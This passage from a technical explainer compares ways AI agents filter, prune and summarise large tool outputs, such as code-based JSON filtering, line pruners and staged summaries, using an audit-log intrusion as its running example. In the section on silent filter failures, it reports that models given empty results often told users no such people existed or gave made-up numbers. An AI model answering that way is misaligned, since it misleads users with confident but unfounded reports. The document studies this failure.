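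The researchers also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning, with a more lenient score that accepted a correct value inside a longer answer. Direct reading then beat code for 8 of 15 models on filtering and for 10 of 15 on calculation. The leading models of 2026 reason before they answer by default, so code may give them little extra accuracy on data that fits in the window. The stronger reason to use code is that the data need not enter the window. The study didn't test that case, because the researchers removed every reply that was too long for the models.

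The overall scores also depend on the mix of questions. One interface, for hotel rooms, supplied 519 of the 1,298 questions, and 352 of those 519 asked for a single value. A company whose agents mostly count and compare would benefit more from code than the overall scores suggest.

A schema helped 14 of the 15 models that wrote code, by up to about 12 percentage points, but fewer than half of the models that read the data directly. A schema gives only the type of a value, and code can fail on details of the value itself. In one interface, the schema described "price" as text, and every price in the data began with "USD". Converting "USD 95" directly to a number crashes the program, and comparing the prices as text ranks "USD 95" above "USD 112" because 9 comes after 1. A model that has seen one real price can write code that removes the letters first. This is why the models wrote the best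 code when they had the full reply in the prompt, and why a shortened reply with one sample entry from each list was better than no reply.

Kate and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers by hand. Some models had taken the right field from the wrong record, such as the area of a different hotel room. Others had confused fields with similar names, such as "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy" in the hotel-room replies, which each hold a different value. Almost all the code written by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 ran without errors, so their mistakes were in the logic and produced no error messages.

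The researchers also estimated how much perfect field filtering could improve accuracy. They used the code behind the correct answers to remove every part of the JSON that a question did not need, which cut the average reply from about 61,000 characters to 5,000. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model, for both direct reading and code. A real filter would not have the correct answers in advance, so these gains are an upper limit.

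### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the IBM-led comparison on the leading models of late 2026, but in related tests newer models also did better using code when there was a lot of data. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents 15 kinds of office task in simulated versions of services such as email, an online shop and a database. With 128,000 tokens of data, GPT-5.2 completed 38.7% of the tasks when it called the tools directly and 49.3% when it could call them from code. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 21.3% to 30.7%, and the open model DeepSeek V3.2 from 10.7% to 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 34.0% to 40.0% with the researchers' version of the method and to 49.3% with Anthropic's own, so the implementation also matters.

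A more recent model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed a larger gap in *ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers kept each task the same while enlarging its database from 99 to 711 kilobytes, and counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in eight attempts. As the data grew, the share of tasks solved with direct calls fell from 95% to 42%, while the share solved with code stayed above 90%. Code's results held steady partly because the researchers had kept only tasks that this model could sometimes solve with code at every database size. That selection does not explain why direct calls did so much worse as the databases grew.

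Weak models may lose accuracy when they switch from direct calls to code. Before any special training, the small model Qwen3-14B passed 12.4% of the tasks in one benchmark with direct calls and only 3.8% with code. After training on code, it passed 45.6%, compared with 29.7% after the same training on direct calls.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen et al., 2026) tested 14 models released up to July 2026. Code matched or beat ordinary tool calls for 11 of them. The other three were older OpenAI models that often wrote line breaks in a form Python can't run. The test covered how models make calls, not how they process the replies, but it suggests that writing code that runs is no longer an obstacle for the leading models.

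### Web pages and Anthropic's token savings

Web pages have less structure than a database reply, but a program can still search them for a heading, a table or a name. In February 2026 Anthropic released a version of its search tool that lets Claude write and run code to filter results before they enter the context. *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that benchmark scores rose by an average of 11 percentage points, with 24% fewer input tokens, in the company's own tests of two models on two benchmarks.

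Both models scored higher with filtering on both benchmarks. On BrowseComp, where the agent has to find one well-hidden fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 46.6% with filtering and 33.3% without it, while Opus 4.6 scored 61.6% and 45.3%. The gains were smaller on DeepsearchQA, where each question has many correct answers. Sonnet rose from 52.6 to 59.4 and Opus from 69.8 to 77.3. The DeepsearchQA score falls when the agent misses answers, so the filter seems to have helped more than it hurt, though Anthropic doesn't report how often it discarded something relevant.

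Filtering reduced token costs for Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks but increased them for Opus 4.6. The company explains that costs depend on how much filtering code the model writes. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so writing long programs can cost more than the filtering saves. The filter is on by default in newer versions of the tool, and developers who want unfiltered results have to switch it off.

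Token savings were larger when Claude called other tools from code. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, average token use on complex research tasks fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose only a little, for example from 25.6% to 28.5% on a test of finding information in internal documents. Anthropic advises developers to describe exactly what each tool returns, so that the model can write correct code for it. It also says the method is less useful when the model should see and reason about all the intermediate results. Investigations often require this, at least until the agent knows what it is looking for.

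Anthropic also reports a much larger reduction, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 (98.7%), but this comes from loading fewer tool descriptions, not from filtering data. The figure appears in a post about agents connected to very many tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for such connections. Most agent software loads the description of every tool before the work begins. If the descriptions are stored as files instead, the agent can open only the few it needs. The post also illustrates data filtering with an agent that sees five rows of a 10,000-row spreadsheet, but it gives no measured result for this example. The audit agent has a handful of tools and an enormous log, so loading fewer descriptions would save almost no tokens.

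### Filters that fail without an error

A filter that runs normally but returns the wrong records is more dangerous than one that crashes, because the agent can detect a crash and try again.

A filter can miss records when a field is renamed. Suppose a software update on 10 November renames "actor" to "principal" in the audit log. A filter on "actor" would miss every later record, including the intruder's login and the change itself. Careful programming can hide the error. The prompt in the IBM-led study included an instruction to check that a field exists and has a value before using it. This check prevents crashes, but it also makes the program silently skip any record with a renamed field.

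Values may also be missing even though the source has them. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 scientific databases available to agents through a shared toolkit. They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases, and missing data or fields were the most common type. One database of metabolic models returned an empty "organism" field for a model whose organism was shown on the database's own website. Another left out the probabilities that a peptide kills microbes or damages blood cells. A filter on any of these fields would have discarded valid records. The researchers tested cases they already suspected, so 91 out of 198 does not measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

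Page limits are a third cause. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that many tools return a first page or a capped list without indicating what they left out, and that a stronger model can't supply this information. Even when more pages are available, an agent may not request them. In one *LOCA-bench* task, an agent had to find all products that met certain criteria in a shop with more than 200 products. It read the first 100, found no match and concluded that there were none. Code can request every page in a loop, but only if the interface shows when there is a next page.

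An empty result may mean that no records match, or that the service didn't understand the request. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *SilentProbe* with a commercial service for finding business contacts. A search for people with the seniority "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results. The same search with "vice_president" returned no results and no error message. When the company size was wrongly formatted, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no size filter. This failure is harder to notice than an empty result, because a long list of real people looks like a proper answer.

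The researchers then gave 12 models ordinary tasks that required such filters. One service accepted at least 18 department names, but its description gave only "executive" as an example. In all 88 attempts, the models used a name that the service did not accept. When the researchers put the full list into the schema, none of 89 attempts had this error. The models tried a different value in only 11 of the 94 conversations that ended with an empty result, and none of those retries worked. In 41% of the 94, the reply to the user stated that no such people existed, and in 12% it gave a made-up number. The researchers have a commercial link to Monid, whose platform they used to reach the services, and they tested only cheap services available there. Their comparison of the same task with and without the full list is still convincing, since only the schema changed.

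Finally, a program may mistake an error message for data. According to the documentation for Anthropic's search tool, a failed search still returns a success code, with the error inside the reply. A search that finds nothing returns an empty list, so a program can tell the two apart if it checks. Other services are less consistent. When the *ProgAgent* researchers switched off their detection of server errors, the success rate of their 14-billion-parameter model on *LOCA-bench* fell from 38.3% to 34.5%. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites an experiment in which an explicit error flag stopped agents from inventing answers after a tool failed.

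An agent can catch many of these failures with simple counts. If the number of results is the same with and without a filter, the service may have ignored it. If the number drops to zero, the agent should check the accepted values before it reports that nothing exists. In the audit log, a count of records per day and per field would show "actor" disappearing on 10 November. Counts would not show that the agent's filter on payment accounts had removed the administrator's record, because that filter should reduce 60,000 records to 20,000. Finding that mistake requires looking at a sample of the discarded records.

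## How well can a model pick out the lines that matter?

Filtering by field works only if the data has fields. Plain-text server logs, stack traces (lists of the function calls that led to a crash), web pages and source code have no schema that a program could use to find the answer, but software can keep some of their lines or passages word for word and drop the rest. The simplest systems choose by position or keyword. Others use a pruner, a model that reads the output and decides which lines to keep. Exact copying protects file paths and identifiers, which He and colleagues found to be highly sensitive to a single wrong character.

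### Position and keywords

Many agents keep only the beginning and end of a long output. *SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the settings of one of them, a simple programming agent called Mini-SWE-Agent. This agent receives any output under 10,000 characters in full. For a longer output, it receives the first and last 5,000 characters, a count of the characters left out, and advice to narrow the command or save the output to a file and search it. This suits a failed build, where the command is at the top and the final error at the bottom, but it would show fewer than 40 of the audit log's 60,000 records.

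BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula from search engines, ranks lines by how many of the question's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. It easily finds a line containing "acct_88213" if the question names that account. It misses lines that answer the question in other words, such as "401 invalid signature" when the question is why a login failed.

### Deleting predictable words

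LLMLingua, a method from 2023, deletes single tokens rather than lines. As *LongLLMLingua* (2023) explains, a small language model estimates the probability p of each token in the prompt, given the text before it. The token's surprise is −ln p, which is 0.05 for a probability of 95% and 6.9 for a probability of 1 in 1,000. LLMLingua deletes the least surprising tokens, on the theory that losing them hardly affects how the larger model interprets the prompt. It compresses instructions, examples and question by different amounts. It processes the text in segments, scoring each token based on the already shortened text before it.

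*LLMLingua* (2023) reports prompts up to 20 times shorter with a loss of 1.5 points on its own tests. But a predictable token can still be essential. Johnson (2026), in *The Perplexity Paradox*, examined 723 tokens and found that numbers in maths problems were more predictable than the words around them, so the compressor tended to delete them. In programming tasks, restoring the signature of the required function (its name and inputs) raised the share of working programs from 5.3% to 39.3%. The samples are small, but the mechanism is plausible and would be a danger in the audit case. The session number 9f3c-71ab is random, so it is hard to predict when it first appears in the intruder's login. When it appears again in the record of the change, a model that has recently read it may predict it easily. The compressor could then delete the value that links the two records.

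Source code suffers badly. Wang and colleagues checked whether code samples were still valid after compression. Only 0.29% were after LLMLingua-2, a successor that uses a trained classifier instead of the surprise score, compared with 87.3% after their own pruner removed whole lines. (Their pruner had the easier job, because a search had already selected complete functions for it.)

Token deletion doesn't reliably save time either. Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues (2026) ran more than 30,000 tests for *Prompt Compression in the Wild* and found speed gains of up to 18% when prompt length, compression and hardware suited each other. Two commercial OpenAI models showed no reliable gain, and some long prompts took more than twice as long. Answer quality did not change significantly in their tests of summarising, programming and question answering. Token deletion may therefore be acceptable when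 the gist of a text is enough, but an agent that has to edit a file needs the exact lines.

### How a pruner chooses lines

The original LLMLingua scores tokens by a general measure, without using the reader's question, so its compression is called query-agnostic. A pruner is query-aware because it uses the current question or task.

In SWE-Pruner, the agent issues a command, such as one that opens a file, and adds a complete question, such as "How is authentication handled?" The software runs the command and holds back the output. A scoring model with 0.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, reads the question and the output together and gives every token a relevance score. The score of a line is the average over its tokens:

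line score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The software keeps every line that scores above 0.5 and passes these lines on unchanged. If the agent writes no question, it receives the full output.

Averaging token scores stops an irrelevant line from being kept because of one stray word, but it can also remove a long line that contains one decisive value. If a log line has ten tokens, and the one identifying the session scores 0.95 while the other nine score 0.4 each, the average is only 0.455 and the filter drops the line.

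The agent also needs to know where lines are missing, which output without line numbers doesn't show. Its instructions therefore recommend commands that number a file's lines before the pruner runs. If the numbers jump from 41 to 97, the agent can tell that 55 lines were removed and read them with a second command that has no question attached.

Some pruners write out the relevant lines instead of scoring every line. This is simple to build, since any language model can do it, but the model may change a character while copying. Software can guard against this by checking that each returned line occurs in the original.

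### Squeez: a test of line selection

*Squeez* (Kovács, 2026) presents a pruner of this kind and a large test for it. Each of the 11,477 examples pairs a narrow question with one tool output, and the task is to return the smallest block of lines that the agent should look at next. Most of the outputs (9,205) came from running 14 kinds of tool, such as file reads, searches and tests, on real software projects. The language model gpt-oss-120b generated another 1,697 synthetic outputs to cover more programming languages and systems. The remaining 575 examples pair a question with an unrelated output, so the correct response is to return nothing.

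The same language model wrote the questions for the real and invented outputs and marked the relevant lines. Kovács set aside 729 examples for testing. A manual review removed 111 as wrong, trivial, too broad or near-duplicates, which left 618. Kovács trained Qwen 3.5 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on another 10,508 examples.

The table compares the trained model with untrained ones and with simple rules that keep about a tenth of the lines. Recall is the share of relevant lines that a method keeps, and precision is the share of kept lines that are relevant.

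| Method | Recall | Precision | Exact matches | Input removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeez (trained, 2 billion parameters) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 49% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B (untrained) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 39% | 92% |
| Kimi K2 (untrained) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 30% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B (untrained) | 0.53 | 0.42 | 19% | 82% |
| Keyword ranking (BM25) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1% | 90% |
| First tenth of lines | 0.14 | 0.07 | 2% | 91% |
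| Random tenth | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1% | 91% |
| Last tenth of lines | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1% | 91% |

Keeping the last lines did worse than keeping random ones. One likely reason is that a third of the full collection is file reads, and the end of a file has no special importance. The rules were also at a disadvantage on short outputs. Python commands returned 60 tokens on average, of which 28 were relevant, so keeping a tenth of the output, or 6 tokens, would lose most of the evidence. The table therefore probably overstates how bad these rules are, but short outputs can hardly explain a gap as wide as 0.22 to 0.86.

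Training improved accuracy more than size did. The untrained Qwen 35B has about 18 times as many parameters as Squeez, though it uses only about 3 billion of them per token. Part of Squeez's lead may come from learning how the model that marked the lines tended to mark them, such as how much context it included around an error, while the larger model had only a written instruction.

When Qwen 35B made a mistake, it often chose something that resembled the right answer. Asked for the commit (a recorded code change) that altered the order of dimensions in a certain function, it chose a plausible but wrong commit about transposing data. In a 176-line service log, it picked a later failure instead of the one in the question. Squeez made similar errors, such as choosing a related commit from the same part of the program.

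In 59 of the test cases, the output contained nothing relevant. Squeez correctly returned nothing in 80% of them, and Qwen 35B in only 7%. Some of that difference comes from formatting, because Qwen 35B sometimes wrote a sentence such as "No relevant lines found", which counted as a wrong answer. These cases were also fairly easy because the output was unrelated to the question, whereas a real log that lacks the answer may still contain many lines that resemble it.

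### What a recall of 0.86 means

A pruner with an average recall of 0.86 can keep all the evidence for 86% of questions or for none of them. Suppose that 100 questions each need a block of ten lines. A pruner that keeps 86 blocks complete and loses the other 14 entirely has an average recall of 0.86. A pruner that drops one line from 60 of the blocks and two lines from the other 40 has the same average recall but leaves no block complete.

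Squeez returned exactly the marked lines in 49% of cases. This measure is too strict for judging whether the evidence survived, because it excludes results that contain every marked line plus one unnecessary line. Kovács doesn't report the share of cases with complete evidence, but it must lie between 49% and 86% if the published recall is an average over cases. At those rates, and assuming independent errors, an investigation that needed evidence from three separate outputs would have all of it in 12% to 64% of cases.

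Scores based on matching lines can favour the less useful selection. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent investigating a bug in which a function calls itself. One pruner kept four isolated lines, with function names but no function bodies. Another kept 30 lines, including the bodies. The four-line version had the higher F1 score, 0.53 against 0.49, because every line it kept was among the marked lines. A language model judge gave the four-line version 2 out of 10 and the 30-line version 8.

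Kovács tested single outputs and did not give the pruned versions to a working agent, so the study doesn't show whether pruning helps or harms the final result. An agent that notices a missing line may need only one more command to get it back, but the task may fail if the agent doesn't notice.

The test outputs were also short, averaging at most a few thousand tokens for the most common tools. If the audit log were plain text, removing 92% would shrink it from 7.2 million tokens to 576,000, which would fit in the window. But Squeez's training inputs were at most 20,000 tokens long, so the software would have to cut the log into about 360 pieces and prune each one separately. If the question were who changed the bank details of acct_88213, nothing in it would point the pruner to a permission record from 3 November that doesn't mention the account. The agent would have to find the change first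 and then ask a new question about the permissions of svc-billing-04.

### Pruning inside working agents

SWE-Pruner and its successor, SWE-Pruner Pro, do have results on complete tasks. SWE-Pruner Pro needs neither a question nor a separate scoring model. As the agent's model reads an output, it computes a list of numbers that represents each token in its context. A small added network uses these numbers to decide whether to keep each token, and a line stays if more than half of its tokens are kept. In the instructions for the models that labelled and judged selections, a marker such as "(filtered 12 lines)" shows where lines were removed.

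The agent sees the full output when it chooses its next step, and the shortened version replaces it only afterwards. This makes the next step safer, but the full output has to fit in the window at least once. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so outside developers can't add it to closed models such as Claude or GPT.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the training examples for SWE-Pruner Pro after seeing what the agent did next. The labels therefore favour lines that are useful for the next step. In the audit case, the permission record becomes useful only several steps after the agent might first read it.

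The main test for both pruners is SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix 500 real software problems and automated tests check each fix. The last column covers all tokens in the first two rows and only input tokens in the others.

| Agent's model | Pruner | Solved without pruning | Solved with pruning | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Pruner | 353 | 360 | −23.1% |
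| GLM 4.6 | SWE-Pruner | 277 | 283 | −38.3% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-Pruner | 326 | 347 | +14.9% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-Pruner Pro | 326 | 345 | +7.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | SWE-Pruner | 341 | 320 | −8.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | SWE-Pruner Pro | 341 | 335 | −13.5% |

The first two rows look like a success, although gains of six or seven tasks in 500 could be chance. In later tests by the same team, the agent running on MiMo solved more tasks with either pruner but used more tokens, because it made more calls. With Qwen, it used fewer tokens but solved fewer tasks. Pruning changes what an agent does next as well as how much it reads, and the direction of the effect seems to depend on the model. Developers therefore can't assume that a pruner tested with Claude will work equally well with another model.

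On one task, an agent without pruning read file after file and hit its limit after 164 steps and 7 million tokens. With SWE-Pruner, it solved the task in 56 steps and 1.2 million tokens. But in a test with questions about code, GLM 4.6 took 29 to 41% more rounds with pruning because it opened more files before answering. It still used fewer tokens overall, and its answers scored about the same.

The two SWE-Pruner papers also compare methods within the same agent. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 31 without compression, 32 with SWE-Pruner, 28 with summaries written by its own model and 27 with LLMLingua-2, which deletes tokens. These differences are too small to prove much on 50 tasks, but there is stronger evidence against token deletion from Oolong, a test in which the agent counts or compares items in a long text. With MiMo, LLMLingua-2 lowered accuracy from 92.4%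 to 87.1% and almost tripled token use, while SWE-Pruner Pro raised accuracy to 94.6% and used 30% fewer tokens.

### A small model that condenses text for a larger one

A model can also condense text in its own words, guided by the question. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, ICLR 2026) studies systems in which a small model (the compressor) reads a long document and a question, then writes a short summary of whatever bears on the question. A larger model (the predictor) answers from the summary alone. The tests used patient records, company reports, scientific papers, chats and web pages.

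Replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen compressor with a 7-billion one raised accuracy on the patient records by 60%. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter predictor with a 405-billion one raised it by at most 12%, and by at most 1% on the company reports. The larger compressor's summaries were also up to 4.6 times shorter. The researchers estimate that it needed only 1.3% more computing work per summary, but this figure is based on the tokens written. Reading a long document still takes several times more computing work with the larger model.

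The compressor matters so much because the predictor can't recover what the summary omits. The paper expresses this through mutual information, which measures how much the summary Z reveals about the document X:

I(X; Z) = average of log [ p(Z given X) / p(Z) ]

The ratio is high when a summary is much more probable given its own document than given documents in general. The answer Y depends on the document X only through the summary Z, so the mutual information I(X; Y) can't exceed I(X; Z), however capable the predictor is. The researchers compared each patient summary with only 20 documents, and the measure stops rising once a summary clearly fits just one of them. A summary could reach that maximum by naming the patient and still leave out the diagnosis.

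The size comparison also depends on the models' starting sizes. The compressors were small enough to gain a lot from growing, whereas the predictors in the headline comparison were already large. Going from a 1-billion-parameter predictor to one with 8 or 70 billion did improve accuracy. The result is good evidence for upgrading a weak compressor before a strong predictor, but it doesn't show that the compressor always matters more. Most of the models were also of an older generation that doesn't reason before answering, and the compressors had no special training for the task. In Squeez, such training made a 2-billion-parameter model better than a model many times its size without it.

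When the compressor caused an error, its summary contained a wrong answer in 36.3% of cases, no answer in 33.3%, and an answer without the necessary details in 30.4%. One question was about a patient's heart procedure in May 1995. The record mentioned the procedure under "Other Diagnoses", but the summary described a hospital stay in 2020 instead. The permission record in the audit log also looks like background, so a summary could omit it in the same way.

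The researchers also built a deep-research system in which the predictor plans eight web searches, compressors condense the results in parallel, and the predictor writes a report. They ran it five times on each of 20 research tasks. With GPT-4o as predictor and 3-billion-parameter compressors, the system achieved 99% of the score that GPT-4o reached with uncompressed search results, for 26% of the GPT-4o fees. With a 14-billion-parameter compressor, it scored 2.3% higher than the uncompressed version for 28.1% of the fees. These fees exclude the cost of running the compressors. The score covers comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well the report follows instructions, so it could be high even if a compressor had got a date or a figure wrong.

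## How does summarising in stages work?

No current model can read a log of 7.2 million tokens at once, so staged summarising cuts the text into chunks, summarises them in separate calls and combines the results. Unlike with truncation or filtering, a model reads every record at least once. But no single call reads the whole log, so a record that matters only because of another one may be dropped before a model can connect them.

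### Merging, running summaries and trees

The usual procedure is to have a model summarise each chunk without seeing the others, join the summaries end to end, and have the model summarise the result. The alternative is a running summary. The model summarises the first chunk, then reads that summary together with the second chunk and writes an updated version, and continues like this to the end of the text. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (Ravaut and colleagues, 2023) writes the two procedures as formulas, where x₁ to xₖ are the chunks and each y is a summary:

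Merging: yᵢ = LLM(xᵢ) for every chunk, then y = LLM(y₁, …, yₖ)

Running summary: yᵢ = LLM(yᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), and the last yᵢ is the result

If the chunk summaries are too long for one call, they have to be merged in more than one step. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) join consecutive summaries until they reach a length limit, summarise each group, and repeat this until one summary is left. This produces a tree in which each level summarises the one below. A tree can also follow the structure of the material. *Repository Intelligence Graph* (2026) describes earlier work in which models summarise a program's functions and then combine those summaries into summaries of files and packages.

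For the audit log, a chunk of 100,000 tokens holds about 833 records, or ten hours of activity, so there are 72 chunks. The figures in the table are for chunk summaries of 1,000 tokens, a running summary of at most 2,000 and a final report of 2,000. The tree merges nine summaries at a time.

| | Merging | Running summary | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 73 | 72 | 81 |
| Rounds that must wait for each other | 2 | 72 | 3 |
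| Input tokens | 7.27 million | 7.34 million | 7.28 million |
| Output tokens, at most | 74,000 | 144,000 | 82,000 |
| Times the model condenses content from chunk 1 | 2 | 72 | 3 |

Reading costs about the same in all three cases, between $58 and $59 at Claude Fable 5.2's list price, but the time differs much more. If a call takes one minute and the service accepts 72 calls at once, merging takes two minutes and a running summary takes 72 minutes. Smaller chunks also need less computation, because attention compares each token with the earlier ones in the same call. Splitting a text into eight equal chunks cuts the number of comparisons to about an eighth, though this doesn't lower the bill for customers who pay by the token.

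A running summary gives each call some information about earlier chunks, but early facts must be kept through many rewrites. Suppose the administrator granted the permission on the morning of 3 November, which puts the record in chunk 6. If the record enters the summary there, it still has to be kept through 66 updates. With a 99% chance of being kept in each update, it reaches the final summary 52% of the time, and with a 95% chance, only 3% of the time. Agents that repeatedly compact their history run the same risk.

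The reading order matters too. If the model reads the log forwards, it reaches the permission record before it has read that anyone changed the bank details. An investigator could have it read the log backwards instead, so that the name svc-billing-04 is already in the summary when the model reaches chunk 6.

### An early comparison on whole books

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared merging and running summaries on 100 recent books averaging 190,000 tokens. GPT-4's context window held only 8,000 tokens at the time, so it processed each book in chunks of 4,096. Four experienced proofreaders read the summaries, marked every passage that confused them, and wrote down the questions it raised.

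The running summaries had 840 marked problems, and the merged ones had 353. The most common problem was missing information about a person, place or object, with 7.3 cases per 100 sentences in running summaries and 3.7 in merged ones. Missing reasons for an event or action were rarer, at 2.8 and 1.2 per 100 sentences.

BooookScore automates this test and gives the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 finds no such problem. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, Claude 2 scored 91.1 for merging and 78.6 for running summaries. With chunks of 88,000 tokens, the scores were nearly equal, at 90.3 and 90.9. At the larger size, an average book needs three chunks instead of 93, so the model rewrites the running summary far fewer times.

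The proofreaders preferred running summaries for detail in 83% of comparisons and merged summaries in 11%. Overall, however, they slightly preferred merged summaries, by 54% to 44%.

But the proofreaders never saw the books, and a summary that leaves out a character altogether can still read clearly. The test therefore measures coherence and can't detect omissions that leave no obvious gap. For example, Chang and colleagues report that when Claude 2 summarised a family saga using the large chunks, it left out the first generation's entire story and concentrated on the end of the book. *Attention Flows* (2026), a study of summaries of 150 novels, also found that models give endings disproportionate space. An audit report skewed in this way would cover late November at length and the 3rd only briefly.

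### The odds that a fact reaches the report

With merging, each chunk summary is 100 times shorter than its chunk, and the report is 36 times shorter than the 72,000 tokens of summaries, for an overall compression ratio of 3,600 to 1. A chunk summary has room for about eight of the chunk's 833 records in full. The report has room for an average of 28 tokens per chunk, less than a quarter of one record.

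Suppose that a fact has a 0.8 chance of getting into its chunk summary and, if it does, a 0.7 chance of getting from there into the report. It then reaches the report with a chance of

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

If three facts each have a 0.56 chance of reaching the report, independently of one another, the chance that all three reach it is 0.56³, or about 0.18. Adding another level of summarising, which each fact again has a 0.7 chance of surviving, lowers the chance to 0.39 for one fact and 0.06 for all three.

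Real facts are unlikely to be independent. The login and the change to the bank details are twelve minutes apart, fall in the same chunk and share a session number, so a summary that includes one will probably include the other. This raises the chance that both survive. If all three facts always survived or disappeared together, the chance of all three surviving would be 0.56.

But including one fact can also leave less room for another. If the report has room for only one sentence about the billing account, mentioning the login may mean leaving out the permission. Since each fact is missing 44% of the time, at least one could be missing every time, and the chance of all three appearing would then be zero. That chance can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.56, and 0.18 is only a reference point within that range.

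The chance of keeping all the evidence also depends on how unequal the odds are. If the login and the change each have a 0.8 chance of reaching the report and the dull permission record has a 0.08 chance, the average is still 0.56. But the chance that all three reach it is only about 0.05, even if they are independent. Like a pruner's recall, the average doesn't show that one record is much more likely to be lost than the others.

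### Records that matter only together

In the audit log, the permission record is in chunk 6 and the other two are in chunk 27, which runs from the evening of 11 November to the following morning. In chunk 6, the permission record looks like one routine change among others. Chunk 27 shows a billing account logging in and editing a payment record, which is what billing accounts do. Nothing in chunk 27 shows that the internet address is new, because the account's earlier logins are in other chunks, or that the account gained the right to edit payment details only nine days before. The models summarising the two chunks could follow their instructions perfectly and still leave out the evidence that matters.

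This loss happens only when summarising in chunks, because a summariser that sees one chunk has no access to its connections with the others. A single-pass summariser has the whole text, though it may still overlook a connection. *From Similarity to Structure* (2026) makes the same general point, that multi-stage summarising may break dependencies between segments.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate this loss from ordinary mistakes. They treat the share of the ideal score that a staged system achieves as a product of three factors:

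ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(merging) × ρ(model)

The task factor is the share that would remain if every chunk result were as good as its format allows and the merging were perfect. The merging factor covers mistakes in combining good chunk results, and the model factor covers mistakes in the chunk results themselves. A stronger model can improve the merging and model factors, but the task factor improves only if the developer changes how the text is divided or what each call returns.

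In tests on inputs of 128,000 tokens, Xu and colleagues found that some tasks split into chunks better than others. Finding the second-smallest number in a long list, for example, splits up easily. GPT-4o got 33% of such questions right in a single pass and the weaker GPT-4o-mini only 11%, but GPT-4o-mini reached 55% when it worked in chunks. Guessing the name of a hidden character from a long script of dialogue does not split up well, because the clues are spread across many conversations. Llama-3.1-70B was right 18% of the time in a single pass, 4% with chunks of 1,000 tokens and 17% with chunks of 64,000 tokens.

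These models date from 2024 and lost much of their accuracy at 128,000 tokens, so chunking was compared against a weak baseline. The leading models of 2026 read inputs of that length far better, so staging helps them less on text that fits in the window. The full audit log is too long to read in a single pass.

### Overlap, questions and excerpts

A simple fix is to overlap neighbouring chunks, so that an event on the border appears whole in at least one of them. Xu and colleagues added an overlap of 1,000 tokens and found little benefit. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, Llama's score fell from 0.63 to 0.54 on questions about long texts, rose from 0.24 to 0.25 on summaries, and stayed at 0.07 on guesses about characters. Overlap can't help the audit agent, because about two million tokens lie between the permission and the change.

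Passing the question down to each chunk works better if the software rewrites it first. Suppose the question asks for the second-smallest number in a long list. If each call returned only the second-smallest number in its own chunk, the merged answer would often be wrong. When the two smallest numbers overall are in different chunks, each is the smallest in its chunk, so no call returns either of them. Xu and colleagues use a planning model that tells each call to return its two smallest numbers, so the combined results always include the right answer. Planned instructions gave noticeably better results than having each call solve the original problem on its own chunk.

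The audit question needs similar rewording, because a call asked only who changed the bank details would skip the permission record, as a pruner would. Asking for all permissions that let an account edit payment details would catch the record, but someone has to think of that question first. Rereading the log to look for svc-billing-04 would double the reading cost to about $115.

Another fix is to carry excerpts from the source up through the levels, so that the merging model can check the summaries against them. Ou and Lapata tested this on 151 American court cases, averaging 156,000 tokens, and 194 novels, averaging 133,000. They used 8,000-token chunks and tried the excerpts both alongside the summaries and in place of them. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B when a trained sentence selector picked the excerpts. The score, a form of F1, compares the facts in each summary with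 those in one written by an expert.

| Method | Court cases | Novels |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, text cut off at the window's limit | 41.5 | 35.2 |
| Merging | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Merging with excerpts alongside the summaries | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Merging with excerpts instead of summaries | 42.7 | 23.5 |

Excerpts helped when they supported the summaries being merged, but did harm when they replaced them. An excerpt uses many words on one event, which leaves less room for others, and Ou and Lapata noticed that summaries built from excerpts alone focused on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. They also checked individual claims in the summaries of one novel. With supporting excerpts, 73% of the claims were correct, compared with 59% for plain merging and 49% for excerpts alone, though one novel is limited evidence.

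The comparison with a single pass favours merging, because Llama's window holds only 128,000 tokens and the single pass missed the end of many documents, while merging covered all of them. For an agent, the gain from supporting excerpts may still be larger than these scores suggest. An expert's plot summary rarely depends on an exact string, but an agent may need one, such as the session number 9f3c-71ab, which must be copied exactly to be useful.

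### Where to cut

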